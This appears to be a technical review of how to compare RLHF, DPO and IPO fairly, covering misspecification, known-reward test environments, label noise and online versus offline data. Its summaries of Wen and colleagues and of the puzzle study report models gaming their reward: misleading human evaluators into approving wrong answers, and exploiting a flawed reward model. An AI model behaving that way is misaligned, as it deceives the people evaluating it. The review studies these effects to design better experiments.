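Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of responses, then trained on 10,000 prompts from the same dataset and evaluated on 2,000 others. An existing model that scores harmlessness served as the true reward. They ran each experiment with three seeds.

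To create the four cases, they restricted which layers could change:

- The adequate reward model was the true reward itself.
- The limited reward model was a copy of the fine-tuned GPT-2 with a scoring layer on top, in which only that layer and the last block could train.
- The adequate policy trained in full.
- The limited policy kept the first half of its blocks frozen.

The results mostly matched the theory. RLHF did better when only the policy was limited, and DPO did better when only the reward model was. When neither was limited, RLHF's advantage grew as the researchers raised the reward scale from 0.4 to 4, which fits the prediction that online DPO's approximation worsens with large rewards. When both were limited, RLHF did worse than DPO. The researchers attribute this to an especially weak reward model, but this result doesn't test the theory, because the theory allows either method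 to win in that case.

This experiment used nonstandard versions of both methods. "DPO" was online DPO, with preference probabilities taken directly from the true reward. Instead of using PPO, "RLHF" sampled pairs of responses and trained the policy by regression to make the difference between their implicit rewards match the difference between their scores. In the case where DPO won, the limited reward model was trained on the dataset's own safety preferences, apparently without relabelling by the true reward. RLHF may therefore have lost because its reward model learned from different labels, as well as because most of that model's layers were frozen.

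To test the effect of the amount of data, the researchers separately trained DPO and a reward model on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, once with labels for the better response and once with labels for the safer one. As predicted, the reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. But this test compared only the learned rewards. The researchers didn't train a policy against the reward model to see whether the advantage carried over. They also used the same learning rate for both methods and did little tuning in any of these experiments.

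Shi and colleagues cite larger studies as support. Xu and colleagues (2024) and Ivison and colleagues found that PPO outperformed DPO when the reward signal was good, while the original DPO paper found that DPO outperformed PPO with a reward model that Shi and colleagues consider weak. These results fit the theory, but the studies also differ in their data, tuning and models, and none of them deliberately varied how much each model could represent.

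### When the choice of comparisons changes the answer

In the examples above, a limited policy left DPO stuck at its starting point. It can also make DPO worse than its starting point, as Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Call them best, middle and worst. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

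best: e^(−θ), middle: e^θ, worst: 1

At θ = 0 the policy is uniform, so its average reward is (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1. A negative θ favours the best response and a positive θ favours the middle one. No value of θ makes both more likely than the worst response.

Gopalan and colleagues varied only how often each pair appears in the data:

| Comparisons: middle–best, best–worst, middle–worst | Method | θ | Probability of best, middle, worst | Average reward |
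|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting policy) | – | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.40 | 0.21, 0.47, 0.32 | 0.895 |
| 5, 5, 50 | IPO | 0.10 | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33 | 0.969 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | −0.43 | 0.48, 0.21, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 10, 10, 10 | IPO | −0.10 | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 1.03 |

With unequal counts, both methods make the best response the least probable of the three, although the labels are not systematically wrong. Fifty of the sixty comparisons are between the middle response and the worst, and the middle one usually wins. The policy can fit those labels only by raising θ, which lowers the probability of the best response. The ten comparisons that involve the best response favour a negative θ, but they are too few to outweigh the rest. When the counts are equal, they do outweigh the rest, and both methods improve on the starting policy.

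A model flexible enough to fit all three comparisons at once would not be affected by their relative frequency, given enough labels for each pair. A limited model has to fit some comparisons badly, and the number of labels for each pair determines which. Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO as projecting the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy can express, weighting each pair by its count.

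IPO appears to do less harm than DPO in the table, again because of scale. The table uses β = 1 for DPO and τ = 1 for IPO, but the conversion for evenly split labels, β = 4τ, suggests τ = 0.25. Solving the IPO loss at that value gives θ = 0.39 with unequal counts and −0.41 with equal ones, almost the same as DPO. IPO's finite target doesn't prevent the harm here because the policy cannot move the best and middle responses independently.

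RLHF would avoid the reversal if its reward model could learn the three rewards correctly. Gopalan and colleagues' approximate solution, which is accurate for large β, gives a θ of −0.5 and an average reward of 1.20 when β = 1. Maximising the objective without the approximation gives a θ of about −1.0 and an average reward of 1.42. So even with equal counts, DPO moves in the right direction but much less far than RLHF. A reward model with the same one-parameter restriction as the policy would produce the same error as DPO.

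It is less clear how much this matters for language models. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to each response's implicit reward so that the policy alone doesn't have to fit all the labels. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also did much better than DPO on smaller models when only the last layer or a small adapter was trained, where misspecification should be worst. These results are consistent with the misspecification explanation, but the experiments did not include RLHF, and the offsets could also help in other ways, such as by absorbing noise in the labels.

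A controlled test could check for misspecification more directly by changing the mix of comparisons while keeping the true reward and the set of responses the same. Each pair would need enough labels to keep sampling noise small. If the policy can represent the right answer, DPO trained to convergence should reach about the same result with either mix. If the result changes, the policy is probably too limited. Repeating the test on the reward model would show whether RLHF has the same weakness.

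## Choosing a test environment in which the true reward is known

A policy can score well with a judge by learning the behavior the judge is meant to reward or by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The judge's scores alone can't distinguish the two. A controlled experiment avoids this problem by grading each policy with the true reward, the scoring rule that generated the labels.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed how far human approval and correctness can diverge. They used PPO to train one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The researchers had the correct answers, but the human evaluators could not see them and had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. RLHF raised approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward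 model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed. With one of the reward models, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterwards.

Programs received a training reward of 1 if they passed the two simplest tests, but they counted as correct only if they passed all the tests, about 34 on average. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate their evaluators, who mostly ran a few simple tests of their own. The study did not include DPO or IPO, so it is not evidence that RLHF misleads people more than they do. But it means that a comparison based on approval alone could rank the most misleading method first.

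### From bandits to human labels

Experimenters can choose from roughly six kinds of environment. Those lower in the table generally have more realistic tasks and a true reward that is harder to know.

| Environment | Source of the true reward | Main benefit | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | a number for each action | the best policy is often computable | little or no generalisation between prompts |
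| Checkable puzzle | a program that verifies answers | exact grading of generated text | few grades between right and wrong |
| Text scored by a rule or fixed classifier | length or sentiment, for example | finely graded scores | the best-scoring text may be useless |
| Gold reward model | a large model trained on human preferences | realistic prompts, unlimited labels | the gold model has flaws of its own |
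| Simulated annotators | none, only prompted language models' choices | human-like disagreement | no scoring rule behind the labels |
| Human labels | none | the preferences that matter in practice | high cost, and no true reward to grade with |

A bandit can have a very large number of possible responses. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024), each response is a sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, which allows 10^20 responses. The paper uses two reward functions, one that peaks among responses the reference policy rarely produces and one that peaks where the policy already puts most of its probability. Offline IPO found better policies than methods that only imitate good responses, but its lead over the best of them was smaller with the second reward function.

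The same study repeated the contrast with text. One task rewarded short responses, and another rewarded responses close to the average length in the dataset. Online DPO beat both offline DPO and PPO on the short-response task, but all the methods did about equally well on the average-length task. An experimenter who ran only the average-length task would conclude that the choice of method hardly matters.

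Length is easy to measure, but the ideal response in the short-response task is an empty one. A fixed classifier gives a less trivial target. Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the true reward in one of their DPO experiments, and Shi and colleagues used a harmlessness model in their work with GPT-2. A known reward also lets the experimenter check a learned reward model throughout training. *D2PO* used this check and found that a reward model's accuracy fell to near chance.

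Gold reward models extend this approach to ordinary instructions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, took a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on these labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and then fell, a direct measurement of over-optimisation. They also found that a reward model needs about 2,000 comparisons before it does much better than chance, which is a useful minimum when planning a dataset. They optimised with PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, but did not test DPO or IPO.

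Gao and colleagues' labelling rule would be a poor default for a test that includes those two methods. They always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, because labels drawn at random had given noisier results. Under that rule, all labels for a given pair agree, however small the difference in score, so DPO's loss has no minimum. The labels also don't show how close each comparison was.

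In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) imitated human annotators more closely. They created 13 simulated annotators by giving OpenAI's models different prompts, then flipped 25% of the training labels at random. Without the flips, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%).

Policies trained on human labels over-optimised, and so did policies trained on simulated labels with added disagreement. Policies trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did not, although that prompt agreed with people at least as well as the 13 annotators did. Labels that are too consistent can therefore hide over-optimisation.

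The simulator ranked methods much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98 across all the systems and 0.94 across the six that the team had trained itself. However, this check did not cover DPO, which Dubois and colleagues did not run with people, or IPO, which did not yet exist. PPO and DPO tied in simulation, each winning 46.8% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model. PPO won 55.1% when people supplied both the training labels and the final judgements. People and simulated annotators both preferred longer responses, but because the simulated labels do not come from a scoring rule, the simulator cannot show whether the extra length made the responses better.

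Human labels cost more. In *AlpacaFarm*, they cost about $3,000 for the 10,000 training pairs and $242 for each model evaluated. Human labels are most useful as a final check on a result from a more controlled environment. An experimenter can also combine human preferences with a known reward. Wen and colleagues did this by training models on preferences but grading them on questions with recorded answers.

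### The (N, K)-Puzzle study

The closest early test of all three methods was *(N, K)-Puzzle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which asked a model to combine N whole numbers between 1 and 13 by arithmetic to reach a target K. For the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6 and the target 24, a correct response is "4+6=10, 10−2=8, 8×3=24". N was 3 or 4 and K was 13, 18, 24, 27 or 34, which gives ten types of puzzle. The researchers excluded two types of medium difficulty, (3, 18) and (4, 27), from training to test generalisation.

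The model had the GPT-2 architecture with 124 million parameters and was trained from scratch. It first learned the format and basic arithmetic from 200,000 examples, then learned to reach the target from 300,000 more. It then solved 43.5% of new puzzles of the familiar types and 8.8% of the held-out types. Every method started from this model.

The true reward was 1 for a correct solution, 0.1 for a response with valid steps that missed the target, and 0 for anything else. To train a reward model, the researchers sampled ten different responses per prompt from the starting model and scored them with this rule. If all ten had the same reward, they sampled another ten. They then tested the reward model by having it choose the best of several responses:

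| Response chosen by | Familiar types, best of 5 | Held-out types, best of 5 | Held-out types, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 60.0% | 10.5% | 12.7% |
| True reward | 61.9% | 14.4% | 26.9% |

On familiar puzzles, the reward model worked almost as well as the true reward. On held-out puzzle types, drawing 20 samples instead of 5 nearly doubled the share of puzzles with at least one correct sample, but the reward model rarely identified it.

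PPO with the true reward kept improving on both sets of puzzles. PPO with the learned reward improved for about 2,500 steps, then fell below the starting model as it learned to produce wrong answers that the reward model scored highly. The reward model gave 4.2 to one response that reached 23 instead of 24, and 6.0 to a correct response to another puzzle.

Zhang and colleagues left the usual KL penalty out of both main PPO runs. They found that a strong penalty stopped the model from learning and a weak one did not prevent the decline. With the learned reward, they instead penalised any response containing a token outside the most probable choices that together make up 95% of the starting model's probability. With neither constraint, accuracy soon dropped to zero.

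DPO and IPO used 86,000 preference pairs. In each pair, the rejected response was a starting-model sample that scored below 1, and the preferred response was a correct solution from the supervised fine-tuning data. Both methods made two passes over the pairs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, with several values of β. DPO needed a larger β to remain stable and avoid overfitting on familiar puzzles. IPO beat the starting model on these puzzles and was not sensitive to β over the range tested.

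The paper contradicts itself about the held-out puzzles. The main text says IPO beat the starting model but DPO did not, even at the best β. The caption to the same results says neither method improved generalisation, and the conclusion says both generalised poorly. The text gives no accuracies for either method. A small gain for IPO would best fit all three statements, but the paper does not support a firm claim that IPO generalises better.

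IPO's lower sensitivity to β fits the theory for labels that always agree, since every preferred response was right and every rejected one wrong. But we would expect DPO to need a larger β anyway, given the conversion β = 4τ near the reference model. The study also can't show how either method performs with wrong labels, because it has almost none.

The reinforcement learning runs also used different data:

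- The reward model learned from at least ten of the starting model's own responses per prompt, while DPO and IPO saw one such response beside a solution from the fine-tuning data.
- PPO generated 2.56 million responses during training, and in one run it received the true reward for each of them.
- The starting model had already trained for ten passes on the fine-tuning data that supplied the preferred solutions. DPO and IPO may therefore have learned partly to separate familiar text from fresh samples.

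PPO with the true reward is a useful upper limit for PPO with a learned reward, but comparing it with DPO or IPO is unfair because they received no scores for new responses. The study shows that a puzzle requiring little compute can expose a flawed reward model, but not which of the three methods is best.

### Bandits and control tasks with extra feedback

The same problem affects two studies that compared DPO and IPO with online learners. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) used a bandit with ten actions and an offline dataset of 20 preference pairs. The paper's proposed algorithm used these pairs, then took 100 further actions and received a numerical reward for each. DPO and IPO in their original forms can use only the pairs.

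Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison is unfair, so they built a hybrid version of DPO. The hybrid uses DPO to estimate a reward for every action, then usually takes the action with the highest estimate and updates the estimates from the rewards it receives. It gets comparable feedback, but its online phase no longer uses DPO's loss. It also requires the value of the lowest true reward, which ordinary DPO is not given. Agnihotri and colleagues describe no equivalent for IPO.

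*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used RiverSwim and MountainCar, two small control tasks that require a sequence of actions. The online learner started from offline preferences and received a new comparison in every episode, while DPO and IPO stayed offline. The researchers concluded that online fine-tuning is necessary to find the best policy. Although the true reward is known exactly in both tasks, the experiment does not show how much of the online learner's advantage came from its algorithm and how much came from its additional labels.

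### Generating labels from a true reward

An experimenter can set up the environment in four steps:

1. Choose the simplest environment in which the effect under study can occur. A bandit is enough to test DPO and IPO on unanimous labels. Testing for misspecification requires a network that shares parameters across many prompts, and testing for over-optimisation requires a reward model that can be wrong.
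2. Write the scoring rule and check some of its grades by hand. One example in the puzzle paper gives full marks to a solution containing "7−7=1". This is probably a misprint for "7/7=1", but a real error of this kind would teach every method the wrong lesson.
3. Score a sample of the starting model's responses. Include one task where high scores are rare and another where they are common, since the length experiments gave different results in these two cases. The position of the training data matters too. In the 100-action bandit from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, the data cluster around two actions while the reward is linear, so one cluster lies in a region of lower reward.
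4. Turn the scores into preference probabilities and draw the labels at random.

The Bradley-Terry model is the natural choice for the fourth step, with an added scale s that controls how consistently labels follow the scores:

P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(s × (r(y_1) − r(y_2)))

For each label, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and marks y_1 as preferred if the number is below this probability. Setting s = ln(p/(1 − p))/d makes the labels favor the higher-scoring response with probability p when the two scores differ by d.

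The puzzle's three grades make a small example. Take a correct answer (score 1), a valid answer that misses the target (0.1) and an invalid answer (0), and choose s so that the correct answer beats the off-target one 75%, 90% or 99% of the time:

| Scale s | Correct beats off-target | Off-target beats invalid | Correct beats invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 75% | 53% | 77% |
| 2.44 | 90% | 56% | 92% |
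| 5.11 | 99% | 62% | 99% |

Under these labels, RLHF and DPO in effect learn the reward s × r, so doubling the scale s also changes their best policy in the same way as halving β. IPO responds differently because its target depends on win probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. A comparison at only one scale could therefore favour one method by accident.

Random flips are another source of noise. If a share f of labels is flipped, a preference probability P becomes f + (1 − 2f)P. Suppose labels otherwise always follow the scores and f is 25%, as in *AlpacaFarm*. Each better answer then beats each worse one 75% of the time, or at odds of 3 to 1. The Bradley-Terry model can't fit this pattern exactly. If the correct answer beats the off-target one at 3 to 1, and the off-target one beats the invalid one at 3 to 1, then under the model, the correct answer must beat the invalid one at 9 to 1,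 or 90% of the time. Adding flips therefore tests the methods' assumptions as well as their tolerance of noise.

A labeller can also be consistently wrong. In both studies with online learners, the simulated labeller has a slightly incorrect copy of the reward and makes random choices based on it. More labels average out the randomness in these choices but do not correct the labeller's mistaken reward. An experiment should vary these two kinds of error separately.

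The amount of label noise can change which method looks better. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) tested versions of DPO and IPO that compare groups of responses instead of single ones. Comparing groups had no advantage with noise-free labels but was more robust when the labels were noisy. A test should therefore include nearly clean labels and at least one realistic level of noise.

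Preferences can also be cyclic, in which case no scoring rule can produce them. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to generate labels that allows for cycles. The experimenter writes a table of win probabilities and draws each label from it. The only requirement is that the probabilities of the two outcomes for each pair add up to one.

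The example becomes cyclic if the invalid answer beats the correct one 60% of the time and the middle row of the table above stays the same. If the reference policy is also uniform and all pairs are equally common, offline IPO favours the answer with the highest average win rate. At τ = 0.1, the trained policy gives the correct answer 65% of the time, the invalid one 27% and the off-target one 8%.

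Calandriello and colleagues prove that online IPO instead targets a Nash equilibrium, which without regularisation is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, the unregularised equilibrium chooses the invalid answer 71% of the time and the correct one 11%, and online IPO's target approaches it as τ shrinks. RLHF and DPO assign each response a single score, which can't represent cyclic preferences.

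No policy here is best against every opponent. The correct answer does best against the uniform reference policy, but the invalid answer usually beats a policy that always gives the correct one. A test with cyclic preferences therefore has to replace the true reward with a win rate against a stated opponent, and the experimenter should choose that opponent before training begins.

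## Giving each method the same data: fixed and freshly sampled responses

Methods that start from the same preference pairs can still train on different data. Standard DPO and IPO train only on those pairs, while RLHF also trains on fresh responses sampled from the policy. RLHF can also use prompts without preference labels, because a reward model can score a response to any prompt. If RLHF performs better, the cause may be its loss, its fresh responses or its extra prompts.

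Fresh responses don't always bring new information about preferences. If a reward model trained on the fixed pairs scores them, every score still derives from the original labels. If the true reward function scores them, as in one of the PPO runs on number puzzles, the online method also receives new labels. A comparison has to state which kind of scoring it allows.

### Crossing the loss with the data

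An experimenter can separate the effects of loss and data by running every loss on both kinds of response:

| Loss | Fixed responses (offline) | Responses from the current policy (online) |
|---|---|---|
| RL | regression on reward differences | standard RLHF |
| DPO | standard DPO | online DPO |
| IPO | standard IPO | online IPO |

Two cells in the same column differ only in the loss, and two cells in the same row differ only in the data. The usual comparison, standard RLHF against standard DPO, changes both the loss and the data. Filling all six cells also lets the experimenter check whether fresh responses help one loss more than another.

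The offline RL cell is the hardest to fill, since PPO and GRPO are designed for the policy's own samples. One solution follows from the formula for the optimal RLHF policy, under which the log-ratio gap between any two responses equals their reward difference divided by β. A program can therefore train the policy on fixed pairs with

offline RL loss = (gap − (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β)²

where r is the learned reward model. The offline method of Fisch and colleagues works this way. The same regression can run on fresh pairs, as in Shi and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2, which keeps the loss identical across the row. Standard RLHF with PPO or GRPO would then be an additional online run.

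The prompts, the reference model and the original labels should also stay the same across the grid. The online cells should share one learned judge, trained on the fixed pairs. Extra prompts should go in a separate run, because only methods with a learned judge can use them.

No existing study fills the whole grid:

| Study | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | IPO | IPO |
| Calandriello and colleagues | DPO, IPO | RL, DPO, IPO |
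| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | DPO | RL |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | DPO, IPO | none |
| *D2PO* | DPO | RL, DPO |

### Coverage

Fixed data have good coverage if they include the responses that the policy will come to prefer. A small example shows what can go wrong without it. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. The fixed data compare only A with B, and A wins 73% of the time. At β = 0.5, DPO's loss is lowest when the gap between A and B is 2, which multiplies the odds of A over B by 7.4. Both of these policies meet that condition:

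| Policy | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays close | 79.3% | 10.7% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Drifts to C | 8.8% | 1.2% | 90% | 1.79 |

If C is a terrible response, the drifting policy performs very badly, but its DPO loss is just as low. IPO has the same problem, though its target for the gap is different. Online training would reveal the problem quickly. The drifting policy writes C nine times out of ten, so 18% of fresh pairs would compare C with another response, and C would usually lose.

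RLHF has some protection even if its reward model has no information about C. The program estimates the KL penalty from the policy's own responses, so at β = 0.5 the drifting policy loses about 0.9 points of reward and the other policy loses about 0.15. DPO and IPO compute their losses only on the fixed pairs, which don't include C.

Poor coverage can also prevent a method from learning a good response. If C is the best of the three, nothing in the fixed data trains DPO or IPO to raise its probability. RLHF will learn to produce C only if the reward model, which has never trained on C either, generalises well enough to score it highly. This fits Tajwar and colleagues' length experiments, in which online DPO had a clear advantage only when the best responses were unlike most of the data.

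### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang and colleagues' comparison of offline and online IPO is the cleanest test of a single row. For each of their four datasets (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena), an 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled the pairs, and its labels were treated as the ground truth. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels. The online runs first used the same labels to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled fresh pairs from the policy. With 32 pairs per step and 4,000 steps, an online run used about 128,000 fresh comparisons without any further labels from the larger model.

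If anything, the design favoured offline training, because the offline labels came from the true judge and the online labels came from an imperfect copy of it. The researchers also pooled offline runs over several learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths, but used one fixed configuration online. Online IPO still reached a higher peak win rate, by a wider margin on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two datasets. The main limitation is that training and evaluation used the same prompts, so the result does not show how well either version generalises.

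Tang and colleagues tested whether coverage explains the advantage of online training. They saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on the saved pairs offline. Using the pairs in their original order repeats the online run. Shuffling them keeps the same coverage, but the pairs no longer match what the policy is likely to write at each point in training. The shuffled pairs were little better than the ordinary offline data, except on Chatbot Arena, where they came close to the online result. For IPO, the point in training at which a comparison appears therefore seems to matter, as well as its presence in the data.

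Training on better responses did not solve the problem either. When both responses in each pair came from the final online policy, which had a high win rate, offline IPO improved only slightly on its starting point. Pairs worked better if at least one response came from the SFT model. This makes sense because the policy itself would write such responses at the start of training. Xu and colleagues similarly found that DPO does poorly when its preference data is unlike the starting model's output.

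The explanation depends partly on the loss. The researchers repeated the experiment with a simpler method that trains only on the preferred response in each pair. With this method, the shuffled online data did about as well as true online training, so coverage could account for most of the difference. The gap between shuffled and online data also narrowed on two of the three tasks as policies grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The gap between ordinary offline data and online data closed more slowly.

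Another result supports grading policies on what they write rather than how well they fit the labels. The online policies wrote better responses than the offline ones, even though they were worse at picking the preferred response in the fixed pairs. Their accuracy stayed slightly below 50%, while the offline policies reached 60% to 70%.

### Three losses on fresh responses

Calandriello and colleagues compared online versions of RL, DPO and IPO on a summarisation task. They trained 770-million-parameter policies with three seeds each, and used Google's PaLM 2 model to pick the better summary in each pair. Online IPO beat online DPO in 60.8% of comparisons and RL in 79.1%. Online DPO beat RL in 72.7%. The standard deviations of these win rates across the nine pairings of seeds were between 1 and 4 percentage points.

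The comparison between DPO and IPO is well matched because both were tested with the same prompts, the same 3-billion-parameter preference model and the same five candidate values of the regularisation strength. The best value was τ = 1 for IPO and β = 5 for DPO, which is close to the conversion β = 4τ.

IPO's advantage here may come from its different objective. Online IPO optimises the chance of winning a comparison, which is also what PaLM 2 was used to measure. The advantage can't come from IPO's finite target for unanimous labels. The preference model gave each fresh pair a probability, and the program applied the loss to both orderings, weighted by that probability, so DPO's loss also has a finite minimum unless the probability is exactly 0 or 1.

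RL's poor result is much less informative, for three reasons:

- The researchers chose the RL checkpoint after 10,000 steps by comparing it with the SFT model. They then chose the best DPO and IPO checkpoints from runs of up to 30,000 steps by testing them against that RL checkpoint.
- RL learned from a reward model that scores one response at a time, while DPO and IPO learned from a preference model that compares two.
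- The RL algorithm was a basic policy gradient with a KL penalty, so the result may not apply to PPO or GRPO.

In the same study, Calandriello and colleagues also ran DPO and IPO offline. The online versions did significantly better at the regularisation strengths tested, but the researchers warn that their setup strongly favours online methods. The starting policy could already write good summaries, so its fresh samples were useful from the first step.

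The prompts probably favoured the online methods too. The labelled pairs came from summaries of Reddit posts, while the online runs and the final evaluation used news articles from the XSum dataset. If the offline models were trained on the Reddit pairs, as the description implies, they were tested on a different kind of text from the one they were trained on. Restricting the online runs to the Reddit prompts would remove this difference.

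### Equal labels, unequal responses

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* is sometimes cited as a matched comparison because both methods used the same labelled pairs. The researchers trained Tulu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, with DPO and with PPO on five preference datasets. For PPO, they fitted the reward model to the same pairs and took the prompts from the same dataset. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average over a broad set of benchmarks, a statistically significant difference. Its lead ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points across the datasets. PPO did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse on truthfulness (by 2.5).

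But the researchers note that PPO also trained on its own fresh responses, so the 0.7 points combine the effects of the loss and the online data. Without an online DPO run, we can't tell how much each contributed.

The study is more useful for judging how much other choices matter:

- **Preference data.** With DPO, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across fourteen datasets. The starting model scored 56.8, so some datasets did harm.
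- **Reward model.** Moving from a 13-billion-parameter reward model to a 70-billion-parameter one had a large effect when the model only had to choose the best of 16 responses. The gain over the starting model rose from 5.8 to 10.3 points. In PPO training, the larger reward model raised the average score only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through better results on school mathematics.
- **Prompts.** Extra prompts helped when they matched the test. PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set raised accuracy on GSM8K from 46% to 62%. A broader mix with added mathematics and coding prompts slightly lowered the overall average, from 62.8 to 62.4.

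Standard DPO cannot use the GSM8K prompts without labelled pairs of answers to them, so a comparison that gives these prompts only to RLHF can be unfair. A developer may reasonably count the ability to use unlabelled prompts as an advantage of RLHF, but it is not an advantage of the RL loss, because online DPO could use the same prompts and reward model.

In one version of the experiment, based on Llama 3 8B, the mixed prompts reduced the average score from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. An experiment that gives extra prompts only to RLHF could therefore make RLHF look better or worse than it is.

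### How fresh the responses need to be

Sampling from the policy at every step takes a lot of compute, and slightly older responses may be good enough. Tang and colleagues varied how thoroughly they shuffled the saved online data. Performance held steady under light shuffling, then fell sharply as the order became more random. Small delays between generating a response and training on it therefore appear to do little harm.

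*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin et al., 2025) later supported this by comparing DPO with GRPO, a modern RL algorithm, on mathematics problems with checkable answers and on open-ended instructions. The study included semi-online training, in which the model that writes the responses is only periodically updated to match the current policy. Online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO performed similarly, and all clearly beat offline DPO.

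This is important evidence that when RLHF beats standard DPO, reinforcement learning may not be the reason, because much of the difference can disappear once DPO has recent responses. But the study does not include IPO, and a result on mathematics with a program checking the answers may not carry over to a reward model that the policy can exploit. Spangher and colleagues' benchmark of seventeen methods also ran DPO online, so its comparison of DPO with PPO is fairer in this respect than most.

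### Sampling can change the target

Changing the source of the responses can also change which policy is optimal, and this affects DPO and IPO differently. For IPO, the optimal gap between two responses i and j has a simple form:

best gap = (average win rate of i − average win rate of j) / τ

Each average depends on which model wrote the training responses, because the opponents are drawn from that model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies the consequences in detail.

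Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 96.4% of the time. These probabilities fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose also that the reference policy is uniform. The table shows how much each optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B, with τ = 0.1 and β = 0.4:

| Share of A, B and C among the sampled responses | IPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 2.8 | 15.6 |
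| 33%, 33%, 33% | 6.6 | 15.6 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 10.1 | 15.6 |
| the policy's own (about 92%, 8%, 1%) | 12.0 | 15.6 |

When most of the data consist of C, A and B have similar average win rates because both nearly always beat C, so IPO's target gap between them is small. As C becomes rarer, the direct comparison between A and B counts for more. The paper proves more generally that, under certain conditions on the preferences, sampling better responses more often widens IPO's target gaps.

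DPO's target stays the same here because the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy can represent the optimum. Calandriello and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF solution also satisfies online DPO's condition for an optimum. If the preferences don't fit that model, sampling affects DPO's target as well. The same is true if the policy is too limited to represent the optimum, as in the earlier example where changing the counts of each pair made DPO favour the wrong response.

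Comparing offline with online training therefore tests slightly different things in the two rows of the grid. For DPO, under the Bradley-Terry model, it tests whether fresh responses help the policy reach the same target, whereas for IPO the target changes too. In the example, online IPO becomes much more concentrated than offline IPO trained mostly on C, even with the same τ. Some of the advantage Tang and colleagues found could come from this change in target, although they compared policies at equal KL divergence, which removes the simplest form of the problem.

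Sampling can even change which response IPO ranks first. For example, A might beat both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. If all three are sampled equally, IPO ranks B first because its average win rate is 61.7%, compared with 53.3% for A, even though A beats B more often than not. If 80% of the sampled responses are A and 10% are each of the others, IPO ranks A first, with an average win rate of 51% against B's 50%. This reversal can't happen under the Bradley-Terry model.

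### When each round supplies the next round's data

Many developers collect fresh responses in rounds. They train a policy, use it to write new responses, label them, and train again. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses this process for IPO, assuming that each round of training reaches the exact optimum.

Cyclic preferences can make the rounds unstable. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 1/2 + a. If the uniform reference policy stays fixed and all the responses come from the latest policy, the even split between the three responses is unstable when

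τ < a / √3

At τ = 0.1, the policy converges if each response wins 60% of the time against the one it beats. If the win rate is 75%, the policy keeps shifting from the response it favours to the one that beats it.

Replacing the reference model after every round means that each round's KL penalty discourages only the latest change, so many small changes can add up to a large one. If the preferences are consistently ordered, as under the Bradley-Terry model with unequal rewards, the policy eventually gives almost all its probability to the best response. Keeping some responses from a fixed source makes oscillation less likely, but it does not prevent this collapse.

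The paper's experiments apply the update formula to thousands of small preference tables built from ratings of model responses, without training a language model. Real training also takes a limited number of steps between refreshes and rarely reaches the optimum, so the exact thresholds may not apply. Experimenters can still avoid one source of confusion by using the same fixed reference model in all six cells, including those that refresh the data in rounds.

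### Choosing the fixed pairs

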